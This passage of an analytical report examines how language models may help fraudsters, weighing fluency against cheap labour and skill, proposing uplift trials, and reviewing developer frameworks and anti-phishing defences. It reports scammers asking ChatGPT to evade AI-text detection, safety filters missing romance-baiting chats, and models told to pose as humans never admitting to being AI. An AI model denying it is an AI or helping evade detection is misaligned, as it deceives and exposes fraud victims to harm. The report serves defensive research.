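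But these helpers provide more than English and code. The FBI says that the workers hire them to avoid detection and to hold more jobs at once. The Korean news article *북, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026) summarises an NBC report on at least 14 Iranians whom North Korean teams had recruited as interview stand-ins since 2024. Some were offered $500 a month, and at least two received job offers from US companies. The teams probably hired them because of stricter identity checks rather than for native English. Some interviewers now ask applicants to make movements that reveal an AI video filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un.

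One hint that the written language barrier has fallen comes from TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*, which reports that the security company Huntress found North Korean applicants seeking work in healthcare, sales and marketing. Sales and marketing depend more on English than on code, and a worker who could barely write an email would be unlikely to last. However, the applicants may have turned to these fields because technology companies have become harder to fool, and an application doesn't show that the worker got the job or could do it.

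### Criminals who lacked only one thing

Two other cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report make it a little easier to distinguish a lack of English from a lack of skill. In one, a criminal based in the UK sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not have built its encryption without Claude. This person probably needed no help with English, though living in the UK does not prove it. In the other, a Russian-speaking developer knew Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

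So the skilled developer, who may well have been a non-native English speaker, used the model for code, which is unsurprising because malware contains little prose for a victim to read. The case shows that a non-native attacker's gain need not have anything to do with language. It can count as an example of AI helping a non-native speaker, but not as evidence that the help came from better fluency.

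### Who gains in customer support

Lawful employers keep records that criminals don't, and they sometimes give a model to some staff before others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and all served small businesses in the United States. The company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, which staff could edit or ignore, and linked to relevant documents.

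Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many customers' problems each person solved per hour. People on the same team received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among those who had it with changes among those who did not have it yet.

| Group | Change with the tool |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.30 an hour (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 an hour (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
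| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 an hour |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Here the least skilled workers gained the most, both in percentage terms and in problems solved per hour. Their 36% gain implies that they went from solving about 1.4 problems an hour to about 1.9, still slightly below the 1.97 that the average worker solved before getting the tool. With the tool, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores, possibly because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

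The tool was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the company's best staff. Beginners therefore picked up the best staff's habits by using it, but the best staff had little to learn from it. Newcomers with the tool did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had another language model score the English in each person's messages from 1 to 5, both for how easy it was to understand and for how much it sounded like a native speaker of American English. After the tool arrived, both scores rose for staff in the United States and rose more for staff in the Philippines.

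The staff's English and output improved together, but the better English probably explains only a small part of the increase in output. About 89% of the staff worked outside the United States, so most of those with more than a year's experience probably did too. They were still not native speakers of American English, yet the tool did not help them solve more problems. Inexperience therefore seems to have mattered more than being a non-native speaker. However, experienced staff may have picked up American phrasing on the job, leaving less for the tool to correct.

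The main weakness of this comparison is that everyone already wrote well. Before the tool arrived, the middle half of the scores for native-sounding English ran from 4.26 to 4.65 out of 5. Many people in the Philippines speak fluent English, and the paper's example of an un-American phrase is a wish to "have a blessed day", which is good English. The study shows that a model can help beginners a great deal when language is hardly a problem, but not how much the same model would help someone whose English was hard for customers to understand.

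### Native and non-native writers

Research on scientific writing covers people with a wider range of English ability, but it mostly shows who uses models. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that, among the papers it examined, those written with a model's help more often had first authors at institutions outside the English-speaking world, though an author's workplace is only a rough guide to their first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites a more direct comparison by Lin and Zhu (2025), who found significantly more model-assisted writing among non-native English speakers than among native speakers.

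Researchers are free to choose their tools, so heavier use suggests that non-native writers expect more benefit. It doesn't show how large the benefit is, or how much of it they already got from translation software and paid editors. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) provides slightly more direct evidence. Its results suggest that models may help some non-native scholars match the dense style of current scientific English, which could make publishing easier. But a paper can match that style and still be rejected. A comparable measure for phishing would count how many emails sounded native without showing how many people paid.

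To compare the gains, a study would need native and non-native writers to do the same task with and without a model, and it would need to judge the results by something other than the quality of the English. The customer-support study has such a measure, but its staff wrote too well to face a real language barrier. The studies of scientists include people who do face one, but they don't measure anything beyond the English.

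### When experts gain more

Beginners don't always benefit most. Brynjolfsson et al. cite experiments by Otis et al. and Perry et al. in which AI help had limited or even negative effects. On the crime forums, people who could already program said models saved them time, while beginners could not spot the models' mistakes.

The kind of help may explain the difference. A support worker only has to judge whether a suggested reply suits the customer, which a beginner can often do, whereas correcting a chatbot's code requires some knowledge of programming. Agents correct much of their own code, so evidence about chatbots from 2023 to 2025 may understate what beginners gain now. But agents also let an expert supervise several tasks at once, so the gap between beginners and experts may not close.

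Expertise also varies within one person, so an expert in one part of a job can gain like a beginner in another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool shortened chats by 15% for the problems a worker had met least often and by 10% for those met most often, after adjusting for how common each problem was overall. A skilled hacker who has never written to an American finance department is a beginner at that part of the fraud. The hacker may lack English, knowledge of how companies approve invoices, or a talent for persuasion, and a model can help with all of them.

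### From support desks to crime

Scam compounds are the closest criminal parallel to a support desk, and their workers also get suggested replies from a model. The customer-support results make it plausible that new recruits gain more than experienced ones, and that they would still get much of that gain if they already wrote good English. The trial in which an AI agent won more trust than people with six hours' training is consistent with this.

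The size of the gain is much less likely to carry over to scams. The support tool was trained on the company's own chats and on records of which ones had ended well, while a scam worker with ChatGPT gets general advice from a model that may refuse to help. Customers also want the support worker to succeed, whereas a fraud victim may become suspicious at any point, and one mistake can end a conversation that has lasted for weeks. But the support tool used GPT-3, a weak model by today's standards, so the 15% average gain could as easily be too low as too high for scam workers.

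The tool's effects on customers may be more relevant to fraud than the gain in speed. Customers wrote friendlier messages, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues read these requests as a sign that the customer doubts the worker's competence. A fraudster would benefit from a similar fall in doubt, but these customers had contacted a real company and had little reason to wonder whether the worker was a criminal.

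The parallel with support work is weaker for other crimes. A support worker's output depends mostly on personal effort and knowledge, and the best rarely solve ten times as many problems as the worst. Criminal incomes can differ far more than that, so percentage gains are a poorer guide to the harm. Unlike support workers, hackers also have to get past defenders.

The software company also chose its workers far more selectively than a scam compound that takes whoever its traffickers deliver. Its customers were American, so it had good reason to reject applicants who wrote poor English, and the people for whom fluency might matter most never entered the study. Some of the compound's workers may barely know the language they have to write in. A model could let them hold conversations they otherwise couldn't, unless ordinary machine translation would already have been good enough.

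## What this means for measuring uplift

The customer-support study revealed little about people with poor English because the company hardly hired any. A trial measuring uplift for attackers can have the same problem. If the gain varies between attackers, the trial's average depends on whom the researchers recruited, and it may be far from the average among criminals.

### How an average hides the effect

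Suppose a model raises the share of targets who give up a password by 2 percentage points when the attacker is a native speaker of their language, and by 12 points when the attacker is not. The average gain in any group is then

average gain = (native share × 2) + (non-native share × 12).

Suppose native English speakers gain 2 points and non-native speakers gain 12. A university that recruits English-speaking students might get a group that is 90% native speakers, whose average gain would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. If 70% of real attackers are non-native speakers, their average gain would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points. The researchers would have measured their participants' gain correctly, but it would be only a third of the gain among attackers.

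Reporting the two groups separately would solve part of the problem, since anyone could then recalculate the average for a different mix of speakers. But a trial with 200 participants would include only 20 non-native speakers, ten with the model and ten without. If the task is scored pass or fail and about a fifth pass, the 95% interval for this group's gain would extend about 35 points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a gain of 12 points.

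An average over attackers also differs from an average over the messages that reach the public. Suppose native speakers are 30% of attackers but send 80% of the messages. The average gain per message is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points, although the average gain per attacker is 9. The per-message average is more useful for estimating harm, and the per-attacker average is more useful for predicting how many people will find fraud worth trying.

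Recruitment can also make it hard to separate the effects of language and skill. These invented figures show the gain, in percentage points, that two explanations might predict for four kinds of attacker.

| Main source of the gain | Native, skilled | Native, unskilled | Non-native, skilled | Non-native, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Skill | 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 |

New recruits in scam compounds often belong in the last column, where both explanations predict the same result. The predictions differ only in the two middle columns. A useful trial therefore needs native speakers with no experience and experienced people working in a language they barely know, even if both groups are rarer among real criminals.

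### A trial that could separate the answers

Researchers can't randomly assign people a first language, but they can assign each participant to write to some targets in their own language and to others in one they know poorly. The participant's general skill stays the same, so a difference in how much the model helps must come from the language and the local knowledge that goes with it. To vary skill, they could recruit both complete beginners and people who persuade others for a living, such as salespeople or the staff who run companies' phishing tests.

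Half of each group would get a search engine, machine translation and a stock of templates, and the other half would get the same tools plus a language model. Without translation in the baseline, the researchers would credit the model with help that Google Translate already gave. Everyone should also have the same amount of time, and the researchers should record how many messages or conversations each person completes. Any labour the model saves would then show up as higher output, even if the individual messages were no better.

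A trial measuring uplift in fraud should test both the ordinary public version of a model and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, evaluators use the second kind to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But many scam workers use the public version, which is unlikely to refuse to translate a friendly message.

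Comparing people with and without a model would measure the total gain but not its source. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could take messages that participants wrote with machine translation and produce several versions of each.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Machine translation as the participant left it | Nothing |
| Corrected by a native-speaking editor | Grammar and spelling |
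| Adjusted further by the editor | Tone and local conventions |
| Adjusted version with facts about the recipient | Personal detail |
| A model's rewrite of the original | Whatever the model chooses to change |

Existing trials don't compare broken and fluent versions of the same message, because their human writers could already write well. In such a comparison, the errors should come from real translations, since readers may react differently to invented typos. People should correct those errors, because a model might also make the message more persuasive.

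The researchers would need to repeat the trial in several languages. The gain in fluency could be small in Spanish, where machine translation was already good, and large in Japanese, where it handled honorifics poorly. In Kinyarwanda the gain could be large or small, because the model may write the language badly too. Testing only in English might therefore underestimate the gain in other languages, and testing only in Japanese might overestimate it.

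Clicks would be a poor main outcome. In Bethany and colleagues' university trial, 1,052 recipients clicked but only 463 typed information into the fake page, and none lost money. A safe simulation could measure something closer to real harm. Volunteers would receive a small sum of real money, invented passwords and a practice inbox. Some messages would be genuine and pay those who responded, while fraudulent ones would take money from anyone who fell for them. Without the genuine messages, volunteers could get a perfect score by ignoring every message. The researchers would count the money lost, the passwords given up and the genuine messages that volunteers ignored out of suspicion.

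Google DeepMind (2026) used a similar structure to study manipulation by AI. It randomly assigned people to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI that explicitly tried to steer them, or an AI that did so less explicitly. It measured their attitudes before and after, observed their behavior, and debriefed them. This design tests how an AI affects the person it talks to. A fraud trial would also need human attackers, some of them working without a model.

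Volunteers using a simulated inbox know that they are in a study, and the prospect of losing $5 of a researcher's money is less frightening than a message about their own bank account. The share of people who fall for each version would probably not carry over to real life, although the ranking of the versions might.

### How many people it would take

The rarer an outcome is, the more people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one rate, *p*₁, to another, *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the message needs about

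*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² recipients.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Recipients per version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on a generic phishing email | 4% to 6% | 1,860 |
| Paying a real fraudster | 0.5% to 0.75% | 15,600 |
| Losing money in a simulation | 20% to 26% | 770 |

The 4% click rate comes from a real trial, and the other rates are guesses. At these rates, an experiment that measured payments would need about 312,000 recipients to test five versions in each of four languages. The simulation would need about 15,400, or fewer if each volunteer read several messages.

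Testing whether non-native speakers gain more than native speakers takes about four times as many people in total as testing for an overall gain of the same size. Each group's gain is already a difference between two uncertain rates, and the test has to compare those two differences.

The number of writers matters as much as the number of recipients. Responses to one person's messages tend to resemble one another, so a thousand readers of the same text provide less information than a thousand readers of different texts. If each writer's messages go to *m* recipients, and *ρ* measures how alike their responses are, *N* recipients are worth only

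*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.02, 40 writers with 100 recipients each provide as much information as about 1,340 independent recipients. The same 4,000 recipients shared among 200 writers are worth about 2,900. A trial with a limited budget should therefore usually recruit more writers before it adds recipients.

### Consent and deception

The trial at TU Braunschweig shows what a university may require even when a study measures only clicks. Czybik and colleagues worked with data protection offices at both the university and their own institution, and ran the experiment as part of training that the administration and staff committee had approved. They read all the emails beforehand and removed four with inappropriate content. They analysed clicks only in aggregate, and anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

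The university's administration and personnel council also insisted on a warning. In a trial of broken text, a warning could make people look for spelling mistakes more than usual, which would exaggerate the value of fluency. Volunteers in a simulation are also on their guard. Researchers could reduce the problem by making most messages genuine and describing the study in general terms, as long as participants agree beforehand that it may involve some deception.

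Excluding older people and past victims of fraud from a trial protects them from distress, but it also removes some of the people from whom fraudsters earn most. A cautious team would leave them out at first and accept that its results might not apply to them. The writers also need limits, because the trial gives them practice at deceiving people. Researchers could deliver all the messages themselves, only to people who had consented, and publish the success rates without the most effective texts.

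### What developers' thresholds cover

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the level at which each requires stronger safeguards. These frameworks mostly do not cover ordinary fraud.

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025, whether or not they involved AI, totaled $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion, the low end of that range. Many victims never report fraud, but a model would still have to increase it enormously to cause severe harm by this definition.

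A result is "net new" if the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Correct Spanish would fail that test because machine translation already provided it, but one person holding a thousand persuasive conversations at once might pass. The criterion therefore favours the cheap-labour answer over the fluency answer, although fraud would still have to meet the other four criteria.

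The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, had four categories, including persuasion, which is closer to fraud. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It now addresses persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The 2025 version includes social engineering only as a possible step in a larger attack that a model carries out without human direction. OpenAI places that ability in a group of risks that need more research before it can set thresholds.

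OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does include "harmful manipulation". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A broad reading of "distortion of human behavior" might include scams, but OpenAI has set no levels for harmful manipulation. The company considers monitoring after release a better response to many such risks than testing before release.

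The same document uses a lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fraud can easily cost the public that much in total, but the losses come from many separate thefts. The average loss in American investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI was $145,000, and at that average it would take about 6,900 victims to reach $1 billion. A scam compound might steal that much over several years without any one theft approaching the threshold.

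Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is even narrower. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current in early December, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for fraud or hacking. Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and addresses other harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

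Google DeepMind comes closest to including social engineering. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, lists the framework's misuse risks as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. The company added manipulation in version 3.0. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the threshold concerns models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in identified high-stakes contexts. Persuading someone to hand over their life savings changes their behaviour, and the stakes are high for the victim, but whether it counts depends on which contexts Google identifies. The company also calls this threshold exploratory.

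Testing for technical skill is much further along. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Public institutes have also run controlled trials of technical skill, including the one that RAND carried out for AISI. OpenAI's rules may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

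If a developer added a test of language uplift, the choice of baseline year could determine the result. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021. For one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A 2023 baseline may suit weapons research, where that year's models were weak. In a fraud test in English, it would remove most of the effect of fluency, because both sides of the comparison would already write well.

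### Is language worth testing?

Measuring language uplift may not help a developer decide whether to release a model, because models that write the major languages well are already free to use, and criminals can download some of them. Suppose a free model raises a non-native fraudster's success rate from 2% to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3% too. Comparing the new model with the tools of 2021 would show that it increases success by half, but withholding it would prevent none of that increase, because the fraudster would keep using the free one.

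Safeguards within the model also offer little help. A scammer's request to translate a polite message looks much like an exporter's, and a model that refused both would be useless to the exporter. Testers' time is also limited, and a hacking test can reveal an ability that earlier models lacked. These are good reasons not to run a large trial of language help before every release.

These reasons are weaker where the ability is not yet common. The first free model to write Kinyarwanda well could let attackers reach victims they could not reach with earlier models. The first to hold a phone call in a convincing native accent could do the same, since at least one North Korean cell still needed English-speaking callers after ChatGPT had written their scripts. A developer could check for such cases cheaply by asking native speakers to compare a new model's output with the output of the best free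 model and translation service. Only a large difference would justify a full trial.

Uplift matters for decisions about monitoring as well as release, because developers who rely on monitoring have to decide which accounts to investigate. OpenAI has described scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than traditional scams, but its records don't show which of those qualities brings in more money.

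Suppose 10,000 accounts translate scam messages and each adds $50 a month to victims' losses, while 200 accounts run automated conversations and each adds $10,000. A team that set priorities by number of accounts would start with the translators. If it can investigate 200 accounts a month, it would prevent $10,000 in losses that way, compared with $2 million if it investigated the automated accounts.

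Developers already use this kind of evidence to detect hacking. After their study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic had updated its automatic detection to look for techniques associated with high risk scores. Spear phishing was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk attackers, so a request for a phishing email was little help in judging how dangerous an account was. But the scores don't measure how much an account's owner stole, so a trial that measured losses could be a better guide for fraud.

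Banks, police forces and the agencies that write public advice can't control which models exist, but they need to know whether clumsy wording protects anyone, and in which languages. One good study would help all of them, and nobody would have to repeat it for each new model. AI companies have little reason to pay for a study that would not affect their releases, so a public institute or a group of banks is a more likely sponsor.

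## What this means for defences

Agencies that advise the public about fraud have had to decide what to say about clumsy wording without knowing how much looking for it protects people. If fluency is the main thing attackers gain from language models, advice to look for bad grammar fails, and so does any filter that relies on how a message reads. Other defences work equally well whether the prose is good or bad, because they check where a message came from, which site is requesting a password, or where money is going.

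### Official advice about spelling

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says in *Recognize and Report Phishing* that poor grammar "used to be" a common sign of phishing, and warns that AI now gives some phishing emails perfect grammar and spelling. It tells readers to look for other signs, such as urgent language and incorrect addresses.

British advice is less consistent. The NCSC's *How To Spot A Scam* mentions bad spelling among the things that used to make scams easier to spot. *How to spot a phishing email*, from the UK government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, still includes spelling and grammar mistakes in its checklist, but notes that phishing emails have become more sophisticated.

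Both positions are defensible, because mistakes in an email are still suspicious even if an email without them is no longer very reassuring. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 emails are phishing, and 2% of genuine emails contain obvious mistakes.

| Share of phishing emails with mistakes | Chance that an email with mistakes is phishing | Chance that a clean email is phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 3% |
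| 30% | 63% | 7% |

If language models cut the share of fraudulent emails that contain typos from 70% to 30%, an email without typos becomes more than twice as likely to be fraudulent. This does most harm to people who check for typos, find none and then click, as some of the university staff in Bethany and colleagues' trial did.

Japanese advice mostly doesn't require people to judge a message's wording. The five rules that Kato's council gives the public do not mention odd Japanese. They include not clicking links in emails and keeping a list of contact details for banks and card companies. In September 2026, Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center advised people to suspect even messages from companies they use, and to open the company's site through a bookmark or its official app. For phone calls, Japanese police tell companies to ring the bank back on its branch or main number.

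Advice to avoid links in messages is hard to follow while honest companies keep sending them. Kato cites guidelines in which Japan's association of securities dealers tells brokers not to put login links in emails or texts unless they have no alternative.

### What training achieves

Many employers also train their staff to recognise phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the four training groups saw training material if they clicked, while those in the control group saw an error page.

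On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a small reduction given that about 12.7% of all the emails drew a click. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about the holiday policy. Staff who had recently taken the mandatory yearly security course were not significantly less likely to click.

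One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and a third of users closed the page immediately, according to UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. People who completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

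In *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found that this kind of training even seemed to make people more likely to fall for phishing. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small benefit. But as Ho and colleagues point out, emails that only warned staff of consequences worked just as well, so the benefit probably came from the reminder rather than the lesson.

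These results suggest that defenders lose little when the training's tip about bad grammar stops working. If a whole page of advice changes the click rate by 1.7 points, removing one line can't make much difference. However, the trials don't measure the value of what staff already knew about bad grammar, and that value could be greater.

Staff seem to be more useful for reporting phishing. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly, without too much extra work. Only one recipient has to report the email. If 100 people receive it and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If better wording halves each person's chance to 5%, the company still gets a report 99.4% of the time. But if the attacker writes to only one person, better wording cuts the chance of a report from 10%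 to 5%. Reporting is therefore a much weaker defence against spear phishing than against generic phishing, even when the generic email is fluent.

Reports from the public also help, and the NCSC says they had led to the removal of scams across 436,000 web addresses by March 2026. But removal is often too slow to protect the first victims. Hiratsuka (2025), in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）* ("Phishing Today and the Latest Countermeasures"), cites guidelines which warn that much of the damage happens within hours of the emails going out. Adding the address to browsers' block lists is faster than getting the site shut down.

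### Filters that learned from English

Email filters can stop a message before anyone reads it, but a filter trained on English may not recognise fraud in another language. In *PhishLLM* (2026), Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui trained six text classifiers on different mixtures of English and Japanese emails and tested them on Japanese ones.

| Japanese share of the training emails | Accuracy on Japanese emails |
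|---|---|
| None | 42–55% |
| 10% | 76–89% |
| 50% | 76–95% |

About 61% of the Japanese emails in the collection were phishing. A filter that labelled every email phishing would therefore have done better than any of the six models that had seen no Japanese examples.

The improvement from adding Japanese examples is probably exaggerated. Two small language models wrote all the Japanese emails. The researchers used versions they had trained further on real phishing to write the phishing emails, and the original versions to write the legitimate ones. A filter could score well just by learning to tell these versions apart. Some of the phishing emails also ended with a notice that they were simulated. Commercial filters also check senders and links, which matter in any language.

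Filters may protect Japanese readers less well than English ones. Hiratsuka says Japan's defences against junk email have been weaker than those in Europe and the United States. A criminal who uses a language model to switch from English to Japanese may therefore gain more from weaker filters than from more trusting readers. Defenders can reduce that advantage by training filters on more Japanese email, however well criminals write.

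Phishers also confuse filters that read the text by filling emails with meaningless characters that the recipient can't see. Hiratsuka argues that filters should treat such hidden text as evidence of phishing, since honest senders have little reason to include it.

### Why detecting model-written text is a poor substitute

If fraudulent emails no longer contain mistakes, a filter could instead look for signs that a language model wrote them. But many honest people use the same models, especially when they write in a foreign language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time often mistook non-native speakers' own English for a model's. A filter with that fault would block genuine emails that an exporter wrote in English as a second language, and might also block those the exporter had used a model to improve.

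Newer detectors of model-written text could be more accurate, but even a perfect one would not separate phishing from legitimate email. Suppose a company receives a million emails, 1,000 of them phishing, and models wrote 800 of the phishing emails and a fifth of the legitimate ones. A perfect detector would flag 200,600 emails, of which only 0.4% would be phishing. It would also miss the 200 phishing emails that people wrote, including any well-written templates from older phishing kits.

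In practice, detectors also have to deal with people who try to evade them. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that had asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many people online regard as a sign of AI writing.

Asking a suspicious contact whether they are an AI is no more reliable. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to pose as people, then asked them such questions 300 times in total. The models never disclosed that they were AIs. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently, but a scammer can choose whichever model most readily denies being an AI.

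### What a model's provider can notice

The company that runs a model can see what scammers type into it, but often can't tell that they are scammers. OpenAI places translation in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A friendly message to someone abroad contains nothing suspicious by itself.

Gressel and colleagues tested how well three common safety filters recognise such messages. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, which covered first contact and trust-building but not the theft. For comparison, they generated 250 conversations of each of three other types. The table shows how many conversations the filters flagged.

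| Conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers put the detection rate for romance-baiting at 0.0% because the filters flagged every one of those conversations for the wrong reason. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged an affectionate joke as harassment. That filter and Google's detect abuse rather than fraud, and they missed all the tax scams too, so their results are weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats, but none of the scams that relied on kindness.

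OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting conversations but only one of the 250 ordinary chats. Even if the flags were mistaken, a difference this large might help an investigator choose which accounts to examine. But the filter may simply have reacted to flirtation, in which case it would also flag genuine couples.

Gressel and colleagues suggest judging whole conversations instead of single messages, and looking for intimacy that grows unusually fast before the conversation turns to money. That should work better, but scam compounds hand victims to senior staff for the final stage. If those staff use another account, or no model at all, the provider never sees the conversation turn to money.

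Patterns across an account could reveal the scam earlier. A lonely person might ask for help with one flirtatious message, but is unlikely to claim to be a jeweller in one chat and a fund manager in another, or to tell forty people the same life story. OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests, partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Looking for these patterns requires closer monitoring of people's private conversations, most of which are innocent.

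Companies can also combine what they know. A messaging service may see an account contact hundreds of strangers, while a model's provider may see someone draft the messages. OpenAI reports that it and Meta have each shared information that contributed to further investigations. But gangs usually try to start again after a ban. When WhatsApp banned one gang's investment groups, the gang told its targets that a competitor had made false reports. Model providers also can't monitor gangs that run freely downloadable models on their own computers.

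Models help potential victims too. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, and says these checks happen millions of times a month. The comparison counts uses, not money saved or lost. Someone who checks a suspicious text may avoid one loss, or might not have paid anyway, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people. OpenAI also has to estimate how many scammers it has failed to detect. Still, a model can help even when a scam message is perfectly written, by pointing out a false address or an implausible offer.

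### Defences that ignore the wording

The remaining defences don't depend on anyone recognising a fraudulent message by its style. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would help, depending on what attackers mainly gain from language models.

| Defence | Fluency | Cheap labour and targeting | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Yes | Yes | Against stolen passwords, but not software flaws |
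| Payment checks and delays | Yes | Yes | Against theft of money, but not of data |
| Sender authentication | Against forged addresses | Against forged addresses | Little |
| Less public personal data | Little | Possibly | Little |
| Action against scam compounds and money launderers | Yes | Yes | Where the attacker has to launder money |

Passkeys replace passwords with something a victim can't type into a fake site. When a customer sets one up, their device creates a pair of linked keys, gives the public key to the bank and keeps the private key secret. To log in, the customer unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and it uses the private key to answer a new challenge from the bank. The device does this only for the bank's real web address. Police in Saitama, near Tokyo, explain in a leaflet that a passkey does not work on a phishing site, and that a thief who intercepted the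 result of a login could do nothing with it.

One-time codes are weaker because a victim can still type one into a fake page, as results at Japan's brokers show. By early July 2025, 79 of them had decided to require a second login step, according to Hiratsuka. Unauthorised trades fell from about ¥219 billion in May to ¥40 billion in June, then rose to ¥53 billion in August, by Kato's figures. The extra step probably helped a great deal but did not give full protection. Hiratsuka also blames the brokers' failure to deal with the phishing emails.

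Passkeys don't help when the victim makes the payment. In a scheme Hiratsuka describes, an email about a card bill led people to the real payment screen of a cashless-payment service, where logging in sent money to the criminals. Victims of romance-baiting also send their money willingly. Only a check on the payment itself could stop these losses.

Japan's card-fraud figures suggest that such checks work. Hiratsuka reports losses of ¥31.5 billion in the first half of 2025, 21% more than a year earlier. Kato's total for the year is ¥51.1 billion, which leaves about ¥19.6 billion for the second half, a third less than in the second half of 2024. There was no sign of a matching fall in phishing. Reports averaged about 209,000 a month over August and September, slightly more than the year's average of about 204,500. A likely cause of the fall in losses is EMV 3-D Secure, a system that checks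 whether an online shopper is the cardholder. Japan has made it compulsory for online shops, and industry guidelines from March 2025 promoted its use by all of them. Better fraud monitoring by card companies could also have contributed.

Delaying unusual transfers gives victims time to talk to someone, and gives banks time to stop the money before a mule passes it on. Whether a bank does this may depend on who bears the loss. Suppose it costs $10 to check a suspicious transfer, and one check in 200 prevents a $5,000 fraud. Those 200 checks cost $2,000 and save $5,000, but the bank loses money on them unless it would have had to refund the victim. Making banks liable gives them a reason to pay for the checks, although some customers may take less care if they expect a refund. Criminals will look for other routes, as they did when Japanese brokers restricted withdrawals.

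Sender authentication lets a mail service detect a forged address. A company publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email, adds a digital signature to each message, and tells other mail services what to do with messages that fail both checks. According to the US guidance summarised in TechTarget's *CISA, NSA, FBI publish phishing guidance*, forgeries of the company's address shouldn't arrive if its policy is to reject such messages. In September 2025, Japan's communications ministry asked telecoms companies to adopt such policies, strengthen their filters, and report their progress every three months.

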